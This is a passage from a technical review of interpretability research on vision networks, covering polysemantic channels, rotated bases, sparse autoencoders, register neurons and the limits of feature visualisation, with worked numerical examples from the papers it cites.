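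This shows that the clusters differ in their effect on the channel, but it is weak evidence that the channel has two meanings. If a channel responds strongly to both columns and foliage, replacing columns with foliage should leave it active. The activation may drop because the patch no longer matches its surroundings, or because the second cluster excites the channel less. A more direct test would be to paste patches from each cluster onto a neutral background and check that both excite the channel.

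### Unrelated images with a feature in common

Images may excite a channel for the same reason even when their CLIP embeddings are far apart or people see no connection between them. Channel 271 of ResNet-50 responds to toy windmills and to dogs. Their CLIP embeddings fall into separate clusters, but Dreyer and colleagues found that similar earlier channels contribute to the response in both cases. They think the channel detects triangular shapes, which occur in the windmills' sails and the dogs' ears. A measure that relies on CLIP could therefore wrongly count this channel as polysemantic.

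In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) developed a heatmap for finding such common features. They studied macaque neurons that respond mainly to bodies but also to certain objects. For each recording site, they trained a model to predict the response to pictures of a monkey from the activations of a ResNet-50. They then used the model to predict responses to objects, which it had not been trained on.

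The predictions correlated significantly and positively with the real responses at 93.7 per cent of sites in one brain region and 95.3 per cent in another. The features that explain the response to bodies therefore explain at least part of the response to objects. But a significant correlation can be weak, so this doesn't rule out additional causes.

To see what an object and a body have in common, they gave each feature i of the network a weight. If aᵢ is its activation for the object, bᵢ its activation for the body and wᵢ its importance to the recording site, the weight is

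βᵢ = (aᵢwᵢ · bᵢwᵢ) / (‖aw‖ · ‖bw‖)

where ‖aw‖ is the length of the list of all products aᵢwᵢ, and ‖bw‖ is the same for the body. The heatmap for each image adds up the gradients of all the features, smoothed and scaled to the same overall size, after multiplying each by βᵢ. A feature appears only if it is active in both images and matters to the site. The weights add up to the cosine similarity of the two lists, so a pair of images with little in common gives two faint heatmaps.

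Hesse and colleagues use almost the same similarity, but they average over the images of each class first. In the example with contributions (4, 0, 3) and (0, 4, 3), the weights would be 0, 0 and 0.36, so both heatmaps would faintly highlight areas of high contrast. A similarity of 0.47 for channel 1660 likewise means that the channel responds partly to something clocks and cauliflowers have in common. Such heatmaps could help show what it is.

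In the macaque recordings, long, thin parts of objects often matched the monkey's arms or shoulders, and compact objects matched crouching poses. Lappe and colleagues chose these examples from sites where the model predicted responses to objects fairly well. Some objects excited a site strongly but shared no visible feature with the bodies that excited it most. Such a site might respond to something unrelated to bodies, but the set of monkey pictures may also have lacked the right pose, or the model may have failed to capture the relevant feature.

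The recordings are only indirect evidence about artificial networks, and each recording site picks up several neurons at once. Lappe and colleagues also applied the method to six artificial units, each built from ResNet-50's features to prefer one category. The heatmaps marked features that the preferred category shared with other images.

### What share of channels is polysemantic

Estimates vary widely, and some studies give no figure at all.

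| Study | Network | What counts as polysemantic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | CLIP | Judgement by eye | 18% of 50 sampled channels |
| Dreyer and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Clearly separate clusters according to CLIP | A few hundred of 2,048 channels |
| Dreyer and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Judgement by eye | 3 of 5 randomly chosen channels |
| Hesse and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Similarity below 0.5 between two classes | No count |
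| Gupta and Kumar | ResNet-50 | High index, with no fixed threshold | No count |

A few hundred channels would be roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the layer. Three out of five is a much larger share, but with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

The number of channels counted as polysemantic depends heavily on the threshold. If every channel with an index above chance counted, the figure of 0.987 would imply that nearly all channels in the last stage of ResNet-50 are polysemantic. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* uses a similarly loose definition for the language model GPT-2, counting a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30 per cent most active for more than one class. The sets of most active neurons for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent. However, two random sets of this size would overlap by 30 per cent, and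 many of the shared neurons may respond to something that all film reviews have in common.

Whether a channel looks polysemantic also depends on how many images are examined, since it may look monosemantic in its top nine images and polysemantic in its top 1,000. The conclusion can also differ depending on whether CLIP, class labels or the connections from earlier channels are used to judge if two images are related, as it does for the windmills and dogs of channel 271.

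The share probably also differs between networks. Dreyer and colleagues found signs that ResNet-34, which has 512 channels in the layer they studied, is less polysemantic than ResNet-101, which has 2,048. If a shortage of channels were the only cause, we might expect the opposite, although the larger network may also have learned more features.

None of these figures uses the stricter definition by Barez and colleagues, which also requires evidence from the network's behaviour.

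## Whether the channel is the right unit to look at

At each position in an image, a layer with 256 channels produces 256 values, which define a point in a space with one axis per channel. The weights in a weighted sum of the channels define a direction in that space, and a single channel is the direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. Researchers can make the usual pictures for any direction by using the weighted sum in place of the channel's value. Since many channels each respond to several unrelated things, another set of directions might give clearer pictures.

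### Random directions and rotated layers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single units with directions chosen at random. Let φ(x) be the list of a layer's values for image x. The top images for unit i are those with the largest ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where eᵢ is the unit's axis, and the top images for a random direction v are those with the largest ⟨φ(x), v⟩. In a network that reads handwritten digits and in AlexNet, the top images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for units. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space rather than in individual units.

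"Intriguing properties of neural networks" relies on judging the images by eye, and its descriptions are loose. It describes one unit as responding to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction as responding to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". Such either-or descriptions fit many sets of digits. The paper also acknowledges that the top-activating images don't explain how a layer behaves on other images.

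Bau and colleagues tested the same idea with labelled pixels. They rotated the 256-dimensional space of AlexNet's conv5 at random, so that each new unit mixed all the channels, and counted how many different concepts still had a matching unit. The count fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

The rotation doesn't destroy any information. If Q is the rotation and g is the rest of the network, then g(QᵀQφ(x)) = g(φ(x)), so a network that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same output. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the layers above a late layer of AlexNet with and without a rotation, and accuracy was 51.7 per cent with it and 51.9 per cent without. A layer can therefore be just as useful for classification even when its individual units match far fewer concepts.

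The two findings are compatible because they rest on different measures. Suppose dogs raise channel A to values spread evenly between 2 and 4, and clocks do the same to channel B. The direction 0.8A + 0.6B then ranges from 1.6 to 3.2 for dogs and from 1.2 to 2.4 for clocks. With enough photographs, its top nine images will all show dogs, just like channel A's. But a threshold of 1.8 admits half of the clocks along with seven-eighths of the dogs. Zhou and colleagues found a rotated unit like this. Its top patches consistently showed heads, but across the whole dataset it overlapped with heads less than the best single channel did.

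The rotation experiment is the stronger evidence because it uses the top 0.5 per cent of responses over a whole dataset instead of a handful of images. It can't detect a direction that responds to something outside its list of labels, but it can't detect such a channel either.

### Why ReLU favours the channel axes

ReLU acts on each channel separately, so it treats the channel axes differently from all other directions. For example, two channels might have the values (3, −1) for one image and (3, −2) for another. ReLU turns both into (3, 0). If we first rotate the axes, so that (a, b) becomes (0.8a − 0.6b, 0.6a + 0.8b), the values are (3, 1) and (3.6, 0.2). These are all positive, so ReLU doesn't change them and the two images remain distinguishable. No later rotation can make the two versions of the layer equivalent.

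Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes a ReLU layer tolerates. A matrix M applied before ReLU is harmless if some matrix N applied afterwards has the same effect:

ReLU(M·h) = N·ReLU(h) for every list of values h

This is possible only if M reorders the channels and multiplies each by a positive number. Every such M maps the set of channel axes onto itself, and the only other finite sets of directions with this property include reversed axes.

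The theorem shows that the channel axes are special to the architecture, but not that training places concepts on them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "privileged basis" hypothesis for the further claim that functions like ReLU encourage features to line up with individual neurons.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the rotation experiment on three ImageNet networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation reduced the number of units that matched a concept. In a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks that ReLU, rotation increased the number. These results support the hypothesis, but both networks without the final ReLU had far fewer matching units before rotation, so they also had fewer to lose.

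Separately trained networks seem to learn many of the same channels, but they also share information that is spread over combinations of channels. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one small network to the later layers of another trained from a different random start. When the connection could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer. When it could mix channels freely, accuracy hardly fell.

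### How many channels a concept takes

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much is lost by looking for a concept in one channel. For each concept, they learned a weight w_k for every channel k in a layer and used the weighted combination to mark the concept's pixels:

M(u, v) = σ( Σ w_k · [A_k(u, v) > T_k] ), summed over channels k

The square bracket is 1 where the channel exceeds T_k, the same threshold Bau and colleagues used, and 0 elsewhere. The function σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as part of the concept if the result is above ½. Fong and Vedaldi also trained a simpler version that only predicts whether the concept appears anywhere in the image.

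In AlexNet's conv5, the learned combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7 per cent of concepts when marking pixels and 88.1 per cent when classifying images. Most of the exceptions were very small objects or concepts with few training examples. Of the 133 concepts for which the combination was worse at classification, 103 had at most 20 positive examples, so the learned weights had probably overfitted.

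The number of channels needed depends on the concept and the task. For marking a concept's pixels, accuracy peaked at about 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For classification, scenes needed about 15 channels and most other kinds of concept about 50. Even the best single channel for a concept often missed it. In many photographs of dogs or trains, the region it marked did not overlap the object at all.

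Fong and Vedaldi also found that many concepts shared the same best channel. Some sharing was unavoidable, because they looked for 682 concepts in layers with far fewer channels. A shared channel is also not necessarily polysemantic. For example, channel 66 of conv5 helped mark sheep, horses and cows, and seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals.

These results show how many channels help a separate program, trained on labels, to find a concept. The network itself may use a different number. The program can use any channel that correlates with dogs, including one that responds to grass. The single-channel view is also less wrong than the figures suggest. For 82 per cent of concepts in conv5, channels that matched the concept better on their own tended to get larger weights in the combination.

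A direction isn't a perfect unit either. When Black and colleagues multiplied all the values in one layer by the same factor, which leaves their direction unchanged, a network's classification of a cougar photograph changed to "cheetah". Scaling can push later neurons above or below zero, so the same direction can have different effects at different strengths. Black and colleagues propose dividing the space into polytopes, regions within which the same later neurons are active and the rest of the network is therefore linear. This describes a ReLU network exactly, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so there are too many to picture one by one.

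### Training a sparse autoencoder on a vision layer

Net2Vec can only find concepts that people have labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead searches for useful directions without labels. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained autoencoders on vision transformers. If h is the list of values at one patch, the autoencoder first computes a longer list f of feature activations and then tries to rebuild h from it:

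f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = V·f + b

W, V, b and c are learned. Each column of V is a direction in the layer, and the corresponding entry of f gives its strength. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises strong or numerous active features. A larger λ gives sparser descriptions but less accurate reconstructions. TopK autoencoders replace the second term with a fixed limit, keeping only the k largest features for each patch.

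In the earlier example of superposition, a dog raises channel A by 1, a bird raises B by 1 and a car raises both by 1. Suppose every column of V has length 1. Describing a car as a dog plus a bird needs strengths totalling 1 + 1 = 2, while a separate car direction, (0.71, 0.71), needs a strength of only 1.41. The penalty helps because it makes training favour the smaller total, and so a separate feature for cars. But the layer has the same values for a dog with a bird as for a car, so the autoencoder would describe both as a car.

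In a convolutional network, each position in the feature maps gives one list h. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training image and trained autoencoders on five billion lists in total. Most positions show background and produce small values, so Gorton sampled positions with large values more often. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as there were channels in the layer, or part of a layer, they described.

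Researchers visualise an autoencoder feature much as they do a channel, with feature maps and top-activating images. Gorton also synthesised images and showed photographs from ten evenly spaced levels of activation.

### Features that no single channel shows

The early layers of InceptionV1 contain a well-studied family of channels that respond to curves, each at its own orientation, but some orientations have no channel. Gorton showed the network artificial curves at many angles and found autoencoder features that responded to the missing orientations, as well as features that matched the known channels. The layer therefore represents curves at the missing orientations too, but in combinations of channels.

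Gorton also split channels that respond to more than one thing. One channel in layer mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder described it mainly with three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised λ, the maximum activation fell for the feature that responded to both and rose for the other two, which suggests that the combined feature was a fault of the autoencoder. But it also means that the features found depend partly on the choice of λ. Gorton presents these cases as examples and doesn't estimate how common they are.

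The choice of which channels to include matters as well. InceptionV1 divides its layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton at first trained autoencoders on one branch at a time. Later autoencoders, trained on the whole mixed3b layer, showed that many features were spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the branch with 5 × 5 filters had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there.

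Stevens and colleagues found features in transformers that would be hard to describe by appearance alone. One feature of CLIP responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They looked for an equivalent in DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without captions. The closest feature responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. If they had tested only pictures of Brazil, they might have given both features the same name.

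In a broader survey, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues examined 200 features in every layer of three transformers, about 6,600 in total. Raters found the features easier to interpret than neurons. Features in early layers mostly responded to colours, lines and other simple patterns, while those in later layers mostly responded to objects and their parts. One first-layer feature responded to L-shaped corners only when the corner fitted inside a single patch. In the second layer of one transformer, the researchers found curve detectors that together covered all orientations, like those in InceptionV1.

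They also compared how well small sets of features and neurons account for the network's decisions. They kept the units that seemed to matter most to the class, replaced the others with their median values, and measured how much of the class score remained. On average, a standard vision transformer kept 94 per cent of the score with features and 61 per cent with neurons, while CLIP kept 82 per cent and 32 per cent. This is good evidence that features are better units in these layers. However, the autoencoders described the lists passed between blocks, where there is no ReLU to favour individual entries, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

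Autoencoder features also have practical uses. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that autoencoder features from DINOv2 performed competitively on images unlike the training data, and that features from image generators could steer the generators' output.

### Objections to autoencoder features

The autoencoder's reconstruction is never complete. Kim and colleagues accepted autoencoders that left up to 15 per cent of the variance in a layer unexplained. When Stevens and colleagues change a feature to test its effect, they calculate the error h − ĥ and add it back, so that the network doesn't lose whatever the autoencoder failed to describe. This makes the edit cleaner, but the network may then use information that appears in none of the feature pictures.

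An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other designs 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. Kim and colleagues used TopK, so these results are less worrying for their survey, but TopK may still miss features that respond to rare objects.

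Like channels, autoencoder features can be dead, so a dictionary of 24,000 features can contain fewer usable ones. Gorton mentions a training adjustment that seemed to help avoid dead features.

The dictionary can also change from one training run to the next. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies that found autoencoders highly sensitive to their settings and random starting weights. Channel 1660 is the same for everyone who opens the same copy of ResNet-50, but two autoencoders trained on its layer may divide the layer's activity differently.

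Partly random autoencoders can do almost as well as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on two language models by holding some of an autoencoder's weights at or near random values and training the rest. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. That limit is tight in 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but it still lets up to 36 per cent of each direction's squared length change, so this version wasn't purely random.

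*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights could produce features that scored close to those from trained models on interpretability. A random network may preserve structure already in its input. These experiments used text, but photographs also have a lot of structure, so the same could happen in vision. Coherent top images are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a feature, as with random directions. A useful control is to train the same autoencoder on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the pictures.

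### Channels for internal bookkeeping

Some units respond to something the network uses for its own calculations rather than to particular image content. In many vision transformers, a few tokens develop a much larger norm (the length of the token's vector) than the rest. These tokens tend to fall on patches that resemble their neighbours, such as plain background.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced these tokens to a few channels. In a version of CLIP with 12 blocks, the large norms appeared after the feed-forward step of layer 6. Fewer than ten of that step's channels were consistently very active on the affected patches, and their feature maps matched the positions of the large norms almost perfectly. They call such channels "register neurons".

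They then moved each register neuron's activity by copying its highest activation to a patch of their choice and setting the neuron to zero at every other patch. The large norm appeared at the chosen patch, and by choosing several patches they could arrange the large norms in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

The affected tokens seem to store information about the whole image. In DINOv2, a simple classifier given only one such token identified ImageNet classes with 84.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.3 per cent for a token from the centre of the image and 85.6 per cent for the class token. The network also depends on this storage. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20 per cent, but it stayed the same when they moved the activity to an extra token outside the image.

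A register neuron's feature map is bright at patches where the network stores information about the rest of the image. These patches might lie over sky or wall, and the neuron's top images might all contain large plain areas, so someone relying on the usual pictures could easily mistake it for a sky detector. Comparing the feature map with a map of the token norms would show that the bright patches have high norms.

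Adding storage tokens during training can prevent the problem. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), a DINOv2 model trained with four extra tokens had no image patches with unusually large norms. But not every transformer needs them. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues found large norms in some small models as well as large ones, but none in the original DINO or the base-sized DINOv2. They also found patches in a larger DINOv2 that received a lot of attention from the class token but didn't have a large norm in the final layer. So a bright patch in an attention map isn't necessarily one of these storage tokens.

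Other units respond to position. Kim and colleagues found autoencoder features that responded to a particular row, column or patch whatever the image showed. Together, these features covered the whole grid. The top images for such a feature may have nothing in common, so it could look polysemantic or meaningless. Averaging its feature map over many unrelated images shows the position it responds to, because the image content averages out and that position stays bright.

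## Images synthesised to excite a channel

Feature visualisation starts from noise and follows the gradient of a unit's activation. The resulting image depends on the unit, but also on how the channel's values are combined, the starting noise and any constraints the researcher adds.

### Neuron and channel objectives

*Feature Visualization* distinguishes a neuron objective, which maximises one channel at one position, from a channel objective, which maximises the whole feature map. Most of its pictures use the channel objective.

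The four-pixel example shows the difference. The channel has the filter (1, −1) and a ReLU, and we limit each pixel to values between 0 and 4.

| Objective | Starting image | Final image | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron at the first position | (2, 1, 2, 1) | (4, 0, 2, 1) | 4 |
| Sum over the channel | (2, 1, 2, 1) | (4, 0, 4, 0) | 8 |
| Sum over the channel | (3, 2, 1, 0) | (4, 2, 1, 0) | 4 |
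| Sum over the channel | (0, 1, 2, 3) | (0, 1, 2, 3) | 0 |

Optimising for a single neuron changes only the pixels in its receptive field and leaves the rest as noise. Optimising for the whole channel fills the image with copies of the pattern, because every copy adds to the channel's summed activation. A single edge is enough to activate the channel in the second row, so the stripes in its image don't show that it detects stripes.

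In the third row, the search stops at half the highest possible value because all three positions are active, so the effects of pixels 2 and 3 cancel and their gradients are zero. In the last row, no position is active, so the search never starts. Random noise in a real image usually activates at least a few positions.

### What the constraints contribute

According to *Feature Visualization*, an unconstrained search usually ends in noise, partly because pooling and filters that move several pixels at a time leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Researchers can reduce this noise by blurring the image between steps or penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also weakens real edges. They can also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Searching only among images that a generative model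 can produce gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the generative model.

Another approach is to describe the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and adjust the waves instead of the pixels. *Feature Visualization* scales the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy. This can change which peak of the channel's activation the search reaches, but not which images are peaks.

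Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that this approach fails on newer networks. Its images for a vision transformer had much more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. They therefore fixed the strength of every wave at its average over many photographs and optimised only the phases, which determine where the crests of the waves fall:

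x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})

Here r contains the fixed strengths, φ contains the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. The method needs only two further constraints, random crops and added noise, while the older method used ten kinds of transformation.

Images that looked more natural produced less activation. For FlexiViT, a vision transformer, images made with random crops and noise raised the chosen class score to 5.1 on average. Without the crops the score was 8.2, and without the crops or the noise it was 11.7, but these images looked less like photographs of the class.

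Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this mixture mathematically. If a(x) is the unit's activation and R(x) a penalty with weight λ, then the image that maximises a(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

e^{a(x)} · e^{−λR(x)}

The penalty acts as an assumption about which images are likely. For example, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels makes the picture smooth whether or not the unit responds more strongly to smooth images.

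An added constraint can greatly change what a synthesised image shows. In one experiment, four images were synthesised for the same feature of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and pushed by different amounts towards a fixed text description. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the score for matching the text rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the images showed quite different things. Knowing that an image strongly excites a unit therefore doesn't tell us which parts of the image are responsible.

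### Whether synthesised images use the same units as photographs

If a synthesised image shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do on the way to the "cat" score. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this in InceptionV1, using class scores because each has a known target, unlike a hidden channel.

They randomly chose ten classes, synthesised ten images for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and recorded the activations in every layer. For each layer, they calculated the average rank correlation between the activations for

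- photographs and synthesised images of the same class (V);
- different photographs of the same class (S);
- photographs of different classes (D).

The result for the layer is

(V − D) / (S − D)

The similarity score is 1 if a synthesised image of a cat resembles photographs of cats as closely as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

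The result was close to 0 in roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Synthesised images could reasonably differ from photographs in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and colours, but the mismatch extended into layers that researchers describe as detecting textures and parts of objects, where a good synthesised image of a cat should resemble a photograph of one. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these images don't explain how the network processes photographs.

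Some of the mismatch may come from layout, because the correlation compares activations position by position. An image full of repeated cat faces could correlate poorly with a photograph of one cat even if both activate the same channels. Averaging each channel over its positions before computing the correlation would show how much layout matters.

To check whether any unusual image would fail, Geirhos and colleagues also recalculated S and D with two other sets of photographs, one with no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these sets were still more similar to each other than synthesised images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. However, this compares unusual photographs with each other. A closer control would compare drawings of cats with photographs of cats, since the network might process drawings differently too.

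The experiment covers only one network, one synthesis method and output units. For a hidden channel, one could use its top-activating images instead of photographs of a class. A picture could also pass the check and still misrepresent what the unit responds to. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, synthesis for a unit that responds only to grass might produce a realistic picture of a cow on grass, which would pass.

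Geirhos and colleagues also showed that people with access to a network can alter its synthesised images while leaving its normal behaviour almost unchanged, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on these images alone.

### What a maximum can guarantee about a unit

A better search would solve only part of the problem, because you can infer little about the rest of a function from even its true maximum. For example, suppose two units each take a weighted sum of two pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

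| Left pixel | Right pixel | Unit P: 0.9·left − 0.1·right + 0.1 | Unit Q: 0.1·left − 0.9·right + 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | 0 | 0 |
| White | White | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Black | Black | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Units P and Q have the same most exciting image and the same least exciting image. But P depends mainly on the left pixel and Q on the right, so they respond very differently to an all-white image. Anyone who sees only the two extreme images has to predict the same response to the all-white image for both units, and that prediction will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

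The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues generalises this. It treats a unit as a function f from images to activations, and assumes a perfect visualisation that gives the most and least exciting images and their activations, f_max and f_min. A user then applies some rule to predict the activation for any other image. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error if the user knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any rule and any unit, another possible unit has the same visualisation and makes the rule's largest error at least this big. No rule can guarantee to tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, either. This remains true even if the user knows that the network was trained to minimise its error, or that the function always rises with the brightness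 of the pixels. The guarantee holds for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single number, because two points determine a line.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that misleading units are possible, but not how often training produces them, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem. The error is also the largest over all possible images, including noise, so predictions for ordinary photographs may be much better. People can predict some units' responses from synthesised images better than chance, which is consistent with the theorem. But the theorem implies that they cannot know in advance, from the images alone, which units they will be right about.

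The theorem also assumes that the user has only the visualisation, but researchers can run any photograph through the network and measure the activation. Replacing synthesised images with a few top-activating photographs wouldn't remove the limit, since two units can share their top five photographs and differ on the sixth.

If simpler functions are easier to understand from their maxima, units that behave more like straight lines should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues found weak support for this in 84 units of InceptionV1. People interpreted units better when the gradient changed direction less at the start of the search (correlation 0.36), but how well they did was unrelated to a measure of how straight the whole path was.

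### Newer ways to synthesise images

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) collect 50 photograph patches that strongly excite a hidden channel. They then adjust a synthetic image to match the distribution of the patches' activations in several layers, rather than to maximise the channel's activation. To compare two feature maps, they sort the values in each and take the mean squared difference. If the map for the real patches is (0, 0, 4), a synthetic image with the map (4, 0, 0) matches perfectly because position doesn't count, while one with (4, 0, 4) has an error of 5.3. Matching the distribution therefore discourages the repetition that maximising a channel's activation rewards.

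Many activations in the patches are unrelated to the chosen channel. If that channel responds to beaks, grass in a patch may still activate other channels. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance to the chosen channel, which they calculate with relevance propagation. They also tried guided backpropagation for this step, which is risky because its maps depend little on the chosen unit.

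ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 per cent of VITAL's class images to the intended class, compared with 29.4 per cent of the images from magnitude-constrained optimisation. But Fel and colleagues reported that six other classifiers recognised 82 to 97 per cent of the images they made with the same method for a different ResNet. The studies used different networks and image sizes, so the method's success seems to depend heavily on the setup.

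Görgün and colleagues compared synthesised images for 90 hidden neurons with the 50 photographs that excited each neuron most. A VITAL image produced the higher activation in about 56 per cent of comparisons, but an image from magnitude-constrained optimisation did so in only 26 per cent, although that method is designed to maximise activation. In another experiment on ResNet-50, however, Geirhos and colleagues found that synthesised images usually activated units far more than photographs did. A synthesised image should be shown with its activation and that of the photographs that excite the unit most, because its appearance doesn't show whether the search succeeded.

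VITAL is also limited by its patches. If a channel responds to dogs and flowers but all 50 patches show dogs, the picture will show only a dog.

The method that Zhou and colleagues proposed in May 2026 can show several things that excite a unit. It draws many images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^{βa(x)}

where p(x) is the probability of a natural image and β controls how strongly the unit's activation counts. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this is the closest to natural images as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. To draw from it, they use a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. At each step, the program estimates the finished image, calculates the gradient of the unit's activation, and nudges the image in that direction.

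Suppose a unit's activation is 2 for dogs, 3 for flowers and 0 for everything else. The table shows how often each category would appear among the samples.

| β | Dogs | Flowers | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (natural images) | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| 1 | 38% | 11% | 51% |
| 2 | 50% | 41% | 9% |

Maximising the activation would show only flowers. With β = 2, both flowers and dogs appear, but dogs appear more often because they are more common in photographs, even though the unit responds more strongly to flowers. How often something appears in the samples therefore does not measure how strongly the unit responds to it.

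Zhou and colleagues mainly tested the method on features of a transcoder (a variant of the sparse autoencoder) trained on DINOv3, so their results are weaker evidence about raw channels. Raters found the method's images clearer than those from magnitude-constrained optimisation at similar activation levels. But the diffusion model tends to produce natural-looking images, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide unnatural patterns that are important to how the network works. The method is also slower than ordinary optimisation.

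Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, look for what a unit ignores. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts with an image x* that strongly excites the unit and searches for an image x that

- makes ‖A(x) − A(x*)‖ as large as possible, where A contains the pixels or the activations of an earlier layer;
- keeps |a(x) − a(x*)| as small as possible, where a is the unit's activation.

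In the two-pixel example, this search would distinguish P from Q by showing which pixel each unit mostly ignores, which the maximum alone can't show. If the left pixel starts white and the right starts black, changing the right pixel to white lowers P only to 0.9, while changing the left pixel to black lowers Q only to 0.9.

Tausani and colleagues applied the method to 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. When they maximised the difference in pixels, the new images were further from the originals than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other, and the units' activations fell by 34 per cent on average. These images differed from the originals mainly in brightness and contrast. Maximising the difference in a middle layer mostly changed texture and colour, while maximising it in a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

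A fall of 34 per cent means that the units weren't fully invariant to these changes. The search also covers only images that a generator trained on natural images can produce, so it may miss others that produce an equivalent response in the unit. Tausani and colleagues also produced such images for units in hidden layers, but most of their analysis concerns output units.

None of the papers on these four methods includes the layer-by-layer check of Geirhos and colleagues among its main results. The closest evidence is from Fel and colleagues, who measured how far their images were from photographs of the same class in the network's intermediate layers. The distance was 19 to 40 per cent smaller than for the older method, depending on the network. But they give no corresponding figure for real photographs, so we can't tell how much of the gap remains. VITAL directly matches activations in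 several layers, so a good result on the layer-by-layer check would partly reflect what the method optimises, especially if the check used the same layers.

### Using a synthesised image to test a name

A single synthesised image can rule out some descriptions of a channel. If the image contains nothing like an eye but excites the channel as strongly as the best photographs of dogs do, the channel doesn't need eyes to respond. The image can't show that the channel responds only to the pattern in it, or that photographs excite the channel through the same pattern.

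Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these images to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always looking at photographs as well. Even forming a hypothesis can be difficult, since raters in a study by Gale and colleagues rarely agreed on an object for hidden units.

When a synthesised picture suggests a pattern, such as fur, a researcher can add the pattern to photographs that don't excite the channel. If the activation doesn't rise, the search may have found a way to excite the channel that plays no part in its response to ordinary photographs.

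## Whether people can predict a channel from its pictures

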